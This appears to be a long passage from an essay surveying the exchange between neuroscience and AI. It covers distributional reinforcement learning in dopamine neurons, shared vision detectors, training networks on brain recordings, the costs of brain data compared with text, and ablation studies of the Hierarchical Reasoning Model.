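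Margarida Sousa and colleagues at the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon extended the idea to time. Their paper, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), uses data from 43 dopamine neurons in six mice. A reward's value is multiplied by a discount factor, γ, for each second of delay. If γ is 0.5, 4 microlitres in two seconds and 2 microlitres in one second are both worth 1. If γ is 0.9, they are worth 3.24 and 1.8. A set of neurons with different values of γ can therefore distinguish rewards that one of those neurons alone would value equally.

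Sousa (2024), a doctoral thesis on the same research, describes an experiment in which odours predicted water after different delays. The neurons responded less to odours that predicted a longer delay, and the rate of this discounting differed reliably between neurons. The team could use the neurons' combined responses to estimate when the water would come. When the experimenters dropped the shortest or longest delay from the task, the neurons' discount rates shifted, apparently to suit the remaining delays.

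Evidence for a distributional code has also come from outside the dopamine system. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports that single neurons in the primate anterior cingulate cortex vary in how much reward they predict. As with dopamine neurons, the more optimistic cells reacted more strongly to good surprises. But the theory did not account for all the diversity in those cells.

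Dopamine neurons might also differ because they do different jobs. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues, in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, recorded from mice learning to link a sound with a reward. Different groups of cells represented sounds, movements and rewards in different ways and sent their signals to different parts of the brain. Lowet and colleagues acknowledge that some rival accounts explain the 2020 data without any code for probabilities. Their striatal recordings are more direct evidence against those accounts than the dopamine data, because activity in the striatum differed between two rewards with the same average. The recordings do not prove that the brain learned the difference with DeepMind's update rule, since other rules can also produce a code for variability.

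### What AI developers gained from the dopamine work

Dabney and Kurth-Nelson write that the 2020 result "validates distributional reinforcement learning" because the brain already uses the algorithm. Gershman calls this role convergence. But by then developers had years of test scores showing that the method worked, and a doubled score gives an engineer a better reason to use an algorithm than evidence from 40 neurons in mice. The experiments did not change the method's equations.

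The follow-up studies came closer to offering something new. Sousa and colleagues simulated a mouse choosing between patches of food. A program that had learned both the size and the timing of rewards could adapt quickly when the mouse became hungry or had less time to feed, by weighing the same stored predictions differently. Joe Paton, the study's senior author, says in the Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025) that such designs could be key to machines that reason more like people.

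For now that is a hope supported by a small simulation. The method is also a hybrid, because the team extended an AI algorithm in a direction that animal behaviour suggested. If developers adopt it, dopamine researchers will have improved an algorithm they borrowed from AI. A company could also reach the same extension without any recordings, since the need to know when a reward will arrive is obvious from the task.

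### Detectors of fine and coarse detail

AI and the brain can also share features that nobody designed. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, examine individual artificial units much as neuroscientists examine cells. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert and colleagues, 2021) describes 15 unexpected units in InceptionV1, an image recognition network. These units respond when one side of a small region contains fine detail and the other contains only coarse, smooth variation.

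They checked this by generating images that excited each unit as strongly as possible, looking at the photographs that excited it most, and tracing its connections. Each detector receives excitation from units that respond to fine patterns on one side and from units that respond to coarse patterns on the other. Such a contrast often occurs where an object in focus meets a blurred background, and the network uses the detectors mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Similar units appeared in three other networks, always about 30% of the way from input to output.

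*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports a related finding in mice. On the first day, the researchers showed a mouse 5,100 photographs while filming the activity of thousands of neurons. Overnight, they trained a digital twin on the recordings and used it to generate 20 images for each chosen neuron, as different from one another as possible but all predicted to drive it strongly. The next day, they showed the images to the same mouse. Across 500 neurons from eight mice, these images produced on average 75% of the response to the neuron's best image, not far below the 85% the twin had predicted.

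For many neurons, the images had two parts. One part of the receptive field responded to a particular texture even when the texture shifted, and the other needed a fixed pattern. To test this, the team built new images with one fixed part and one textured part. These images drove the neurons 86% as strongly as the original varied images did, while images made of texture alone reached only 31%. In 77% of neurons, the textured part responded most strongly to finer detail than the fixed part did. The team also used the twin to test pictures of bird outlines filled with stripes. Almost all the simulated neurons responded most strongly to a picture that contained a boundary, most often one where the fineness of the stripes changed.

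Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that researchers had rediscovered in mice a mechanism that interpretability research had first found in AI. In *Neuroscience → AI*, slides for a US National Academies forum, Patel (2023) had used this mechanism, a type of detector, as an example of how AI can generate hypotheses about the brain.

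The AI finding came first, but the mouse experiment was not a direct test of it. Ding and colleagues describe a data-driven search that made few assumptions about what they would find. The mouse cells also differ from the artificial detectors, which are defined by fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. Unlike the cells, the detectors are not known to have one part that tolerates shifts and another that does not. Both are sensitive to a change in spatial detail, which Andreas Tolias, quoted by the University of Göttingen, says is the kind of signal needed to separate an object from its background.

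Both groups also used similar methods. The interpretability researchers had generated varied images that all excited one artificial unit, and the neuroscientists used the twin to do much the same for living cells. However, the twin was itself a convolutional network, so it might have made the mouse cells appear to have features that belong to such networks. The tests in living mice largely address this concern for the two-part structure, but the evidence for the preference for boundaries in striped pictures comes from the twin alone.

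The networks had already learned these detectors from ordinary photographs, so the finding gave AI developers nothing to add. The resemblance is still useful to interpretability researchers, who want to know whether the features they describe are specific to one network design. If mice and several networks develop similar detectors, those detectors probably reflect something about images.

Patel, who worked on the MICrONS project, thinks it did not have more impact on AI because engineers mostly need more data and computation, and do not seem to need a deep understanding of intelligence. He argues that ideas from neuroscience are easy to try in a program, but that expensive experiments should face much more scepticism when their backers promise advances in AI. He admits that he cannot prove such experiments will never help, and makes an exception for very large models of how brain areas respond.

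### Programs that write the hypotheses

In the cases so far, people noticed that an algorithm or feature from AI might apply to the brain. Language models can now propose the hypotheses too. In 2025 Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CogFunSearch, in which a language model writes short programs that predict an animal's next choice from its past choices and rewards. Software fits each program to the data and scores its predictions on choices not used in the fitting. The language model then receives the better programs and tries to improve them. The team used data from people, rats and fruit flies that repeatedly chose between options with uncertain rewards. For all three, the best programs predicted choices better than the leading models scientists had written by hand.

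In the same year, Eser Aygün and colleagues at Google applied a more general system to the brain. Its language model repeatedly rewrites scientific software, and a search procedure selects which version to develop further. One of its tasks was to forecast the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish from their recent activity. The resulting model made more accurate forecasts than existing models designed by people, including a network that treated the recordings as three-dimensional video and needed much more computation.

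A program can make better predictions without offering a better explanation. The zebrafish program only had to predict the next few moments of activity, and a general method for forecasting time series can do that without representing how the fish's neurons affect one another. The behavioural programs are easier to learn from because they are short and readable, so a scientist can ask whether a line of code corresponds to something an animal does. But very different programs may predict the same choices almost equally well, and only a new experiment could then distinguish between them.

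Neither system has given AI developers a new learning method from the brain. The choice tasks are so simple that existing algorithms handle them well, and a model of a zebrafish's brain activity is useful mainly to zebrafish researchers. These systems could matter more later. It took years for someone to find the right theory to explain the dopamine recordings, whereas a language model can write and test thousands of candidate theories against a dataset. If one of them describes how an animal learns something that current AI learns badly, it would already be a program that developers could run.

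## Training AI on recordings of brain activity

Engineers usually can't copy something the brain does until someone has worked out what it is doing. AI developers could skip that step by using recordings of brain activity as training data. A network trained to match the recordings might acquire useful features of the brain that no neuroscientist has described. Gershman argues that nobody can find a principle in neural data without knowing what to look for, but that would matter less if developers could use the principle without finding it.

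### Adding the brain to the loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. Neural regularisation adds a second term:

total loss = task loss + α × brain loss.

The task loss measures how wrong the network's answers are, and the brain loss measures how much its internal activity differs from the recordings. The number α sets the weight of the brain loss. If α is zero, training is ordinary, and if α is very large, the network matches the recordings but performs its task worse. Developers need the recordings only during training.

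Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, used this method with mice. They showed the animals 5,100 grey photographs for half a second each, while recording about 8,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex. For each pair of photographs, they calculated how similar the neurons' responses were, on a scale from −1 to 1, and did the same for an image network's internal features. The brain loss for a pair was

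(arctanh S_network − arctanh S_mouse)²,

where S is the similarity and arctanh stretches out the ends of the scale. If a pair has a similarity of 0.8 in the mouse and 0.2 in the network, the loss is (1.099 − 0.203)² ≈ 0.80. Training then pushes the network to treat the two pictures as more alike.

The team trained the network to sort small grey pictures into ten categories and tested it on pictures with random noise added. At the highest noise level, it classified about 50% correctly, compared with about 20% for the same network without the brain term. It did slightly worse on clean pictures.

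Li and colleagues also trained networks on the same extra photographs with scrambled similarities, or with similarities from another image network. Both substitutes made the networks more robust, but less than the mouse data did. The mouse data gave this larger boost only when the team first trained a predictive model, an early digital twin, on the recordings and used its cleaner predictions. Single responses in the raw recordings were too noisy.

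### What scrambled recordings can do

Later experiments with monkeys made it less clear how much the content of the recordings matters. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022) used recordings of about a hundred neurons per animal from the first visual area of anaesthetised monkeys. Networks trained with real recordings and those trained with shuffled ones differed in accuracy by at most 0.4%. The real recordings helped only against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to a picture designed to cause a mistake.

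*Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) also reports better robustness from real monkey data, and notes that scrambled data did not bring similar benefits in the mouse experiment. In 2022, Joel Dapello and colleagues matched a network to recordings from a higher visual area, the inferotemporal cortex of macaques. They reported that this made the network's behaviour more human-like and its answers more robust to adversarial changes (cited in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, 2024).

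Robustness is therefore the best-supported benefit for vision, but engineers can also get it by including adversarial pictures in the training data. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) suggests that this already makes networks as robust as the corresponding neurons. Part of the gain from brain data may also come simply from making networks rely on coarse detail. In 2023 Zhe Li and several colleagues from the mouse study reported that robust image networks do rely on it, and developers can filter out fine detail without recording from any animal.

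### Tuning speech models on brain scans

Recent work mostly uses brain recordings from people, and starts with a model that has already learned its task. In brain-tuning, researchers continue the model's training by having it predict brain scans. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (Moussa, Klakow and Toneva, 2024) applied this to three speech models of about 90 million parameters each. The fMRI data came from eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. The team tuned a separate copy of each model for each person, training it to predict activity in 30,000 to 50,000 voxels of the scan from 16-second stretches of audio, with no task loss.

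Two of the three models then predicted new scans of the brain's language areas about 30% better. The third, the part of OpenAI's Whisper that processes sound, showed no significant gain. But all three improved on tasks that didn't involve brain scans, such as recognising words, identifying speech sounds and classifying types of sentence. The exception was recognising emotions, where one model improved slightly and two got slightly worse. Two of the models were tuned on less than 0.7% as much audio as they had originally trained on.

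The controls in this study were unusually thorough:

- **Scrambled scans.** Models tuned on scans that did not match the audio generally did worse than the original models.
- **The same audio without scans.** Further training on the stories alone left performance on the tasks about where it was.
- **A larger model in place of the brain.** Models tuned to predict the internal activity of an 800-million-parameter speech model did as well as the originals or better, but generally not as well as the brain-tuned ones.

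The gain therefore came from the match between the sounds and the brain recordings, not just from extra training. In a further control, Moussa and colleagues tuned the speech models on the internal activity of two text models, GPT-2 and Llama 2. Performance improved on the two tasks that had benefited most from brain-tuning. Part of what the scans added seems to be knowledge of meaning, which language models already get from text, so the gain may not matter much to leading developers.

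### Language models

A fairer test is whether scans improve a model that has already learned from text. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, which trained some models to fit brain activity less well, also tuned versions of BERT, GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to fit it better. The scans came from people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or a set of spoken-word stories. Training combined a loss for fitting the scans with the usual loss for predicting words.

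On more than 200 tests of linguistic knowledge, the brain-tuned models beat a control trained with scrambled scans in every combination of model and dataset. They beat the original, untuned models in most combinations. The second comparison matters more to developers, who would not use brain data just to beat a scrambled control. The control is also an imperfect match, because its training pushed it away from predicting the scrambled scans, while brain-tuning pushed the other models towards predicting the real ones.

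Researchers have tried the idea on a growing range of problems. *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control* (2026) applies it to the control of movement, and reviews earlier work in which training on brain scans improved speech recognition, several hearing tasks and multilingual language models. Moussa and Toneva's *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) trains on several people's scans together, which also improved performance on tasks involving meaning.

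The largest model in the experiments described here had about a billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. It is still unclear whether the gains would hold in frontier models.

### Why the benefit should shrink with scale

There is a theoretical reason to doubt it. Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, calculated how many labelled examples a set of brain recordings can replace. Pitkow had also worked on the mouse experiment. Their model is deliberately simple. Both the brain's responses and the correct answers are weighted sums of the inputs, plus noise. With unlimited brain data and a large number of labels, the recordings are worth

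v = σ²(D − d)² / (D m²)

extra labels. Here D is the number of inputs, such as pixels, and d is the number of features that the recordings capture. The noise in the labels is σ², and m measures how much of the task depends on features that the recordings miss.

For an example based on fMRI, Lewis and colleagues set D at 4,096, d at 410 and m at 0.05, and their assumptions about noise imply a σ² of about 15. That gives

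v = 15 × 3,686² / (4,096 × 0.0025) ≈ 20 million labels.

Scanning more people cannot raise the value of the recordings above this ceiling. If the recordings replace v labels, a developer with n labels saves a fraction v/(n + v) of the labels it would otherwise need, or about 1% if n is two billion and 0.001% if n is two trillion.

The theory also accounts for some of the experimental results. In this model, the network learns to ignore features of a picture that neurons do not respond to, which makes it harder to mislead with irrelevant changes. Even recordings unrelated to the task help slightly, because they make the network less likely to fit noise. Some of the scrambled controls had roughly this effect.

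Lewis and colleagues find that brain data are worth buying only under narrow conditions. In one version of the fMRI example, they are no longer worth buying once a brain response costs 20 times as much as a label. Suppose a scanner costs $500 an hour, a person who labels pictures earns $15 an hour, and both produce one example every two seconds. A brain response then costs 33 times as much as a label, so the developer should spend the whole budget on labels. Real networks and brains are not linear, so these thresholds are only rough guides. But the team chose settings that favoured brain data, which makes the result more discouraging.

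### Gwern's argument

The pseudonymous writer Gwern made a much more ambitious case for brain data in 2020, soon after GPT-3 had shown how much a model could learn from text. Gwern argued that researchers will have to spend decades scanning smaller pieces of many brains before anyone scans a whole human brain, and that the activity and wiring in those early scans encode both knowledge of the world and the algorithms of general intelligence. A network trained to imitate them would have a large head start, as GPT-3 did after training on text, and could then learn other things quickly.

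Training on incomplete data from many brains might therefore produce powerful AI years or decades before anyone emulates a single person. The AI would not be a copy of anyone, so it would lack whatever safety an emulation offers. Gwern challenged doubters to explain what else people would be doing with such expensive data in the meantime.

The reversed flow of ideas strengthens this form of the spillover objection, because better AI can extract more from the same recordings. The mouse experiment is a small example, since its recordings became useful only after a neural network removed the noise. Gwern's later essay *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* proposes training one large model on every available kind of brain data from as many subjects as possible. As this model improved, each new brain would need less scanning.

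One objection is that evolution adapted the brain's design to biological neurons, so its wiring may be of little use to artificial ones. Training a network to imitate brain activity partly avoids this problem, because the network can produce similar activity with different wiring. Another difficulty, which the essay itself describes, is that brain data are scattered and uneven. A recording of single neurons may come from one mouse, a wiring map from another and an electrical recording of the whole brain from a third, while some regions have hardly any data.

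Evidence on pooling data from many brains is mixed. *MEG-XL* (2026) describes a model that decodes language from magnetic recordings of the brain. Training first on recordings from many people helped when there were only a few hours of data for each new person, but a model trained from scratch did better once there was enough data from one person. The paper also cites a study in which other large brain models improved on ordinary methods by only 1–2%. These comparisons all measure how well models decode brain signals, and a model that does this well need not be any better at reasoning.

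### Information per hour and per dollar

A rough calculation shows how far brain data are from playing the role that text played. The fMRI example of Lewis and colleagues has 410 independent features and one scan every two seconds. In each feature, the signal from the stimulus is twice as strong as the brain's own variability. If averaging over voxels removes all the noise of the scanner, a standard formula from information theory gives

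410 × ½ log₂(1 + 2) ≈ 325 bits per scan,

or 585,000 bits per hour. This is generous, because fMRI follows blood flow, which takes several seconds to respond, so successive scans overlap.

For comparison, MIT CSAIL's *Using Deep Learning to Uncover the Brain* describes recordings from electrodes inside the brains of ten people watching films. The recordings cover 223,000 spoken words in about 43 hours. At an assumed 10 bits per word, the dialogue in an hour of film contains about 52,000 bits. An hour of fMRI could thus hold 11 times as much information as the words a person hears in that time, but most of that information would be about the film or story, which the developer already has.

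The scans in the brain-tuning study by Moussa and colleagues total 51 hours and carry as many bits as three million words. The table shows how much scanning would match the text used to train a language model, assuming a token also carries 10 bits, scanning costs $500 an hour, and collecting and cleaning a million tokens of existing text costs $1.

| Text to match | Hours of fMRI | Cost of scanning | Cost of text |
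|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion tokens (a small research model) | 5.1 million | $2.6 billion | $300,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens (a large commercial model) | 256 million | $128 billion | $15 million |

On these assumptions, a bit from a brain scan costs about 8,500 times as much as a bit of existing text. It would have to be thousands of times more useful to be worth buying, and experiments so far have shown no sign of that for speech, language or vision. But newly written text can cost more than fMRI data. If an expert earns $50 an hour and writes 500 words in that time, the text costs $100 per 10,000 bits, compared with about $9 for fMRI. Brain data could therefore compete where suitable text does not exist and people would have to write it.

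Better recordings would change the result more than a change in any of these prices. Researchers can record about a million neurons at once in a mouse. If each neuron supplied one independent bit per second, an hour would yield 3.6 billion bits, and about 42,000 hours would match 15 trillion tokens. The actual yield would be lower because neurons repeat much of one another's information, and recordings from mice would contain no knowledge of mathematics or law. But recordings of this quality from human brains would make Gwern's argument much stronger, and researchers working on brain emulation aim to produce them.

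### Recording what text leaves out

Some researchers accept that brain data generally cannot compete with text for training AI, and propose using them for abilities that text conveys badly. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) lists several, including monitoring one's own mistakes, switching strategy, and continuing to learn throughout life. People's writing reveals little about how they do these things. The paper's survey of 21 datasets with many hours of scans per person found that most cover vision and language, which AI has already mastered.

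Mineault and colleagues propose training AI on recordings of people's brains during games and other demanding tasks, along with their eye movements and spoken thoughts. They acknowledge that nobody has scaling laws to predict how much brain data this would take. They suggest about 500 hours as a first milestone, which would cost $250,000 in scanner time at $500 an hour, so money is no obstacle to trying.

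A greater risk to the proposal, as the paper concedes, is that ordinary AI progress will close the gaps first. The paper uses the ARC-AGI puzzles, particularly ARC-AGI-2, to illustrate flexibility that people have and AI models lack. But AI models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 have risen steeply since the test came out in 2025, with no sign that brain recordings contributed.

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) proposes using brain data only for a few valuable steps in training. Developers now use people's ratings to teach a model which answers are better, and written examples to teach it to reason step by step. Brain signals could supplement both, perhaps by showing how strongly a person prefers an answer or which considerations led to it. The paper reports no experiments, and Donoso works for a neurotechnology company.

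### Companies collecting brain data

At least one company collects brain data expressly to train AI. Zander Labs' *Aligned Machines* describes human cognition as "AI's missing training modality". The company makes portable headsets for electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through the scalp, and wants to turn the recordings into training signals for robots, self-driving cars and personal assistants. For example, if EEG showed that a passenger was alarmed when a car braked, the car's software could treat the reaction as a correction. In 2023 the company won a €30 million contract from Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency to develop technology that responds to a user's mental state.

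Others collect more data for narrower purposes. Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans* reports that Conduit, a San Francisco start-up, recorded thousands of people over six months. It is training models to predict what a person is about to say or type from the preceding seconds of brain activity. Hemispheric, an Israeli company, has more than 250,000 hours of recordings from over 100,000 people, according to CTech's *After six years in stealth, Hemispheric emerges with $52 million*. It used them to train a six-billion-parameter model. Ynetnews' *The Israeli startup that cracked the brain's code with AI* explains that the model should give clinicians objective measurements of brain activity. Medical uses like this partly answer Gwern's question about what people would do with the data.

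If Hemispheric's $52 million in funding covered all its work, each hour of data cost at most about $208. EEG is so noisy that an hour of it is unlikely to hold as much information as estimated for an hour of fMRI. Even if it did, the whole collection would equal about 15 billion tokens of text, a thousandth of the 15 trillion in the table.

*Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) warns that treating brain data as a general resource for AI will probably increase the incentive to collect it outside clinics and laboratories. That could happen without any research on brain emulation, because companies collecting such data record from outside the skull, in people who are awake and doing ordinary things, and don't need connectomes or recordings of single neurons.

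## Testing designs borrowed from the brain

Training on brain recordings lets engineers use the brain without understanding it. They can also take a principle that neuroscientists have already described and build it into a program or a chip. To learn whether the borrowed part helps, researchers run an ablation, in which they remove or replace the part, keep everything else the same and measure the difference.

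### Three gaps and a roadmap

Zador and colleagues focus their 2026 paper on three weaknesses of current AI that they doubt larger models and more data will fix. AI performs poorly in the physical world, it stops learning when training ends, and it needs far more energy and data than an animal does. They propose principles from neuroscience to address each weakness.

For the physical world, they recommend designing a robot's body and its controller together. A fly's visual system suits the motion its flight produces, and springy tendons do part of the work of walking, which leaves the nervous system less to control. They also want robots to learn by predicting the results of their own actions, as infants appear to. According to predictive coding, an influential theory of this kind, each level of the cortex predicts its input and passes on only the errors. They acknowledge that direct evidence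 for it is still contested.

Zador and colleagues' main principle for learning is to combine memory systems that work at different speeds. The hippocampus stores single events after one or a few exposures, while the cortex slowly extracts what many events have in common. Chemicals such as dopamine and acetylcholine influence when synapses change and by how much. The researchers also want quick reflexes beneath slower, more flexible control. One human reflex keeps the gaze steady when the head moves, with a delay of about 10 milliseconds. If new glasses make it inaccurate, the cerebellum recalibrates it over hours or days, and the correction then moves into the faster reflex circuit.

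The brain's energy efficiency comes partly from its layout. A conventional computer keeps memory and processor apart, and moving data between them takes far more energy than the arithmetic. Synapses and neurons store and process information in the same place, and only a small fraction of neurons fire at any moment.

The paper turns these principles into a roadmap:

| Gap | Goals within 5 years | Goals within 10–20 years |
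|---|---|---|
| Physical world | Realistic simulated bodies; robots that withdraw from damage | Robots that work alongside people in unfamiliar places |
| Learning | Several memory systems in one model; signals that control when it learns | Agents that learn for years without losing old skills |
| Efficiency | Brain-like chips in wearable devices; wider uses for smartphone AI chips | A supercomputer that matches today's large clusters on less than a kilowatt |

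One part of the roadmap overlaps with emulation research. Zador and colleagues want connectome-based models of whole brains, each with a simulated body, as a platform for work on all three problems. They consider a coarse model of the mouse brain feasible within five years, and aim for a primate model in ten years and a human model in twenty. They describe the human model as a future source of design principles for AI. This is close to what people who raise the spillover objection predict, but Zador and colleagues regard it as a benefit. They also concede that a connectome alone is not enough.

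### How far the gaps have closed

The gap in physical skill has narrowed but is still wide. Zador and colleagues point out that no robot can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. They also cite legged robots that walk over natural terrain and a learned controller that races drones at champion level. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots putting away dishes and tidying bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though the robots made some mistakes. These advances came mainly from simulation, human demonstrations and models already trained on images and text. The household robots had conventional bodies, so designing body and controller together contributed little.

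The learning gap has changed less, and developers mainly compensate for it by giving the model a search tool, letting it keep notes, or extending its context window, the amount of text it can use at once. Context windows have grown from thousands of tokens to millions. Zador and colleagues call these methods workarounds because none of them lets a model update what it knows as it gains experience. For many purposes, an assistant that rereads its notes on a customer can serve her about as well as one that remembers her. But notes are a poor substitute for a skill that improves with practice. Of the three gaps, this is the one where a discovery about the brain could help most.

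They overstate one point about learning when they write that a language model has no internal signal that it is making something up. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large language models can estimate fairly well whether their own answers are right. Models still invent facts, but not because they lack any such signal.

Zador and colleagues compare the roughly 50 gigawatt-hours needed to train a frontier language model with the 20 watts a brain uses. Over 20 years a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours, so training takes about 14,000 times as much. But developers train a model once and then run many copies. Spread over 100 million users, 50 gigawatt-hours is half a kilowatt-hour each, about what a brain uses in a day. Answering users' questions takes more energy, but the comparison with a single brain still exaggerates the waste.

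Comparing how much data children and models need has a similar flaw. A child can learn to recognise dogs from a few examples, but only after evolution has shaped the brain and the child has spent months looking at other things. A trained language model can also learn a new category from a few examples in its prompt. Developers have reduced the cost of a given level of performance mostly through better training data, better training methods and less precise arithmetic, none of which required new facts about the brain.

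### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, a small network that solves puzzles without writing out its reasoning in words. Most of the team worked at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. HRM is a good test case because several independent groups have analyzed its components.

They based it on the observation that higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower areas do. They also pointed to the brain's slow theta rhythm, at 4–8 cycles per second, and its fast gamma rhythm, at 30–100. HRM has a fast module, f_L, and a slow one, f_H, each a four-layer transformer with its own state:

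z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L),

where x is the puzzle, z_L the fast state and z_H the slow one. In the experiments, the fast module runs twice for each run of the slow one. One pass consists of two such cycles: fast, fast, slow, fast, fast, slow. An output layer then converts the slow state into an answer.

An outer loop repeats the pass up to 16 times, each time starting from the states at the end of the previous pass. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every pass and adjusts the weights, a method called deep supervision. With four layers in each module and six module runs per pass, 16 passes make 4 × 6 × 16 = 384 layers of processing.

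Training a looped network normally requires storing every intermediate state and working backwards through all of them. HRM goes back only through the last step of each module. This saves memory, and Sapient's researchers argued that it is also more realistic, because a brain probably does not replay its whole history of activity to learn.

HRM has about 27 million parameters and learned each type of puzzle from roughly 1,000 examples, not counting altered copies. It solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus and 74.5% of a set of large mazes. On ARC-AGI-1, where the solver must infer a rule from two or three pairs of coloured grids, it scored 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini.

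The team also compared HRM with the mouse cortex, using the participation ratio, which measures how many dimensions a network's activity spreads over:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along dimension i. Two dimensions with equal variance give a ratio of 2, and variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2. In the trained HRM, the ratio was 90 for the slow state and 30 for the fast one. In mice, too, activity in higher areas of the cortex spreads over more dimensions than in lower ones. An untrained HRM had about 41 for both. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Since the answer comes from the slow state, the slow state may simply vary more because answers do.

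### What the ablations found

ARC Prize, the team that runs the ARC-AGI tests, examined HRM in August 2025. It reported in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The first score was impressive for such a small model. But when the team replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system, the score fell by at most about five percentage points. Even that difference may overstate the value of the hierarchy, because HRM used more computation and nobody had tuned the transformer.

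The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing a second pass raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both were limited to one pass when answering.

HRM was also less general than it seemed from its score. Each version of each task had an identification code, and during training HRM learned which transformation went with which code. With each question it received this code rather than the task's example grids, so it could not attempt a task whose code was not in its training data. When ARC Prize trained it only on the examples from the tasks in the test, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% when it also trained on other tasks. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) counts 449 million parameters for the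 codes, on top of the 27 million in the network.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) dropped the brain analogy. Its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has one two-layer network and seven million parameters. TRM keeps two states, but the paper describes them as a current answer and the working notes behind it. The network repeatedly updates the notes, then uses them to improve the answer. TRM beat HRM on all four tests, scoring 87.4% on Sudoku (in a five-million-parameter version), 85.3% on mazes, 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

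The table shows what happened when researchers changed one part at a time. The Sudoku figures are for versions of TRM.

| Change | Test | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace both modules with a plain transformer | ARC-AGI-1 | 39.0% | 35.7% | ARC Prize |
| Remove deep supervision | ARC-AGI-1 | 39% | 19% | ARC Prize |
| Merge the fast and slow networks | Sudoku | 82.4% | 87.4% | Jolicoeur-Martineau |
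| Train through a full cycle, not just the last steps | Sudoku | 56.5% | 87.4% | Jolicoeur-Martineau |
| Merge the two states | Sudoku | 87.4% | 71.9% | Jolicoeur-Martineau |

HRM's gain therefore came mainly from repeatedly refining an answer, with a correction after each attempt during training. ARC Prize also found it essential to train on many rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of each puzzle. Engineers already had these methods, and the Universal Transformer of 2018 had combined a similar loop with a learned decision about when to stop. The training shortcut that Sapient had defended as biologically realistic seriously hurt performance when used in TRM.

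### Whether different speeds still help

Merging the two states did lower TRM's score, which might mean that the brain analogy was partly right. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, looked for the reason. They used a single state s, but let each number in it change at its own rate:

s ← (1 − a)s + a × new output.

If a is 1, the network replaces the number at every step. If a is 1/49, the slowest rate in the Sudoku model, an output keeps 54% of its original weight after 30 more steps. The network can use the whole state, but it takes its answer only from the slower half. With the same number of parameters and the same computation, this model beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku and matched it on mazes.

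Glass and colleagues think that the slow part prevents overfitting, in which a network memorises its training puzzles instead of learning to solve new ones. In their runs, a plain single-state model solved over 99% of the training puzzles but at most 57% of new ones. Running parts of a network at different speeds may therefore be useful, though not for the reason Sapient proposed. Engineers had already used recurrent networks with several speeds for years, and Glass and colleagues cite those networks as the precedent for their method.

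HRM's modules also don't behave consistently like a slow planner and a fast worker. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) altered HRM's states while it worked. In Sudoku, the slow state held the developing solution, and freezing the fast state made almost no difference. In mazes, the fast state held the developing path, and replacing it with the fast state from another maze destroyed 43–56% of the valid paths. A recurrent transformer with only one state also did slightly better than HRM at Sudoku. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and separate modules with equal numbers of parameters and found that neither was consistently better across its puzzles.

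The evidence from language models is more mixed. In *HRM-Text*, a paper from Sapient and MIT, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a version of HRM with a billion parameters for about $1,500. It scored 60.7% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, in the range of some open models with several times as many parameters. But much of the gain came from changes that also helped an ordinary transformer. A transformer trained with the same amount of computation scored 40.6%, and this rose to 53.2% when the team trained it only to predict answers to instructions and let it read each instruction as a whole. Switching to HRM added about 7.5 points. HRM scored four points higher than a larger transformer that used slightly more computation.

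In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) isolated the fast and slow states more strictly. They trained language models with 730 million parameters on 336 billion tokens, holding parameters and computation constant. Adding the two states improved three of ten test scores by more than a point and lowered three others by more than a point. The largest change was a drop from 29.2% to 22.0% on a mathematics test. Both states used the same module, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from separate modules like those in HRM-Text. They also trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be chance.

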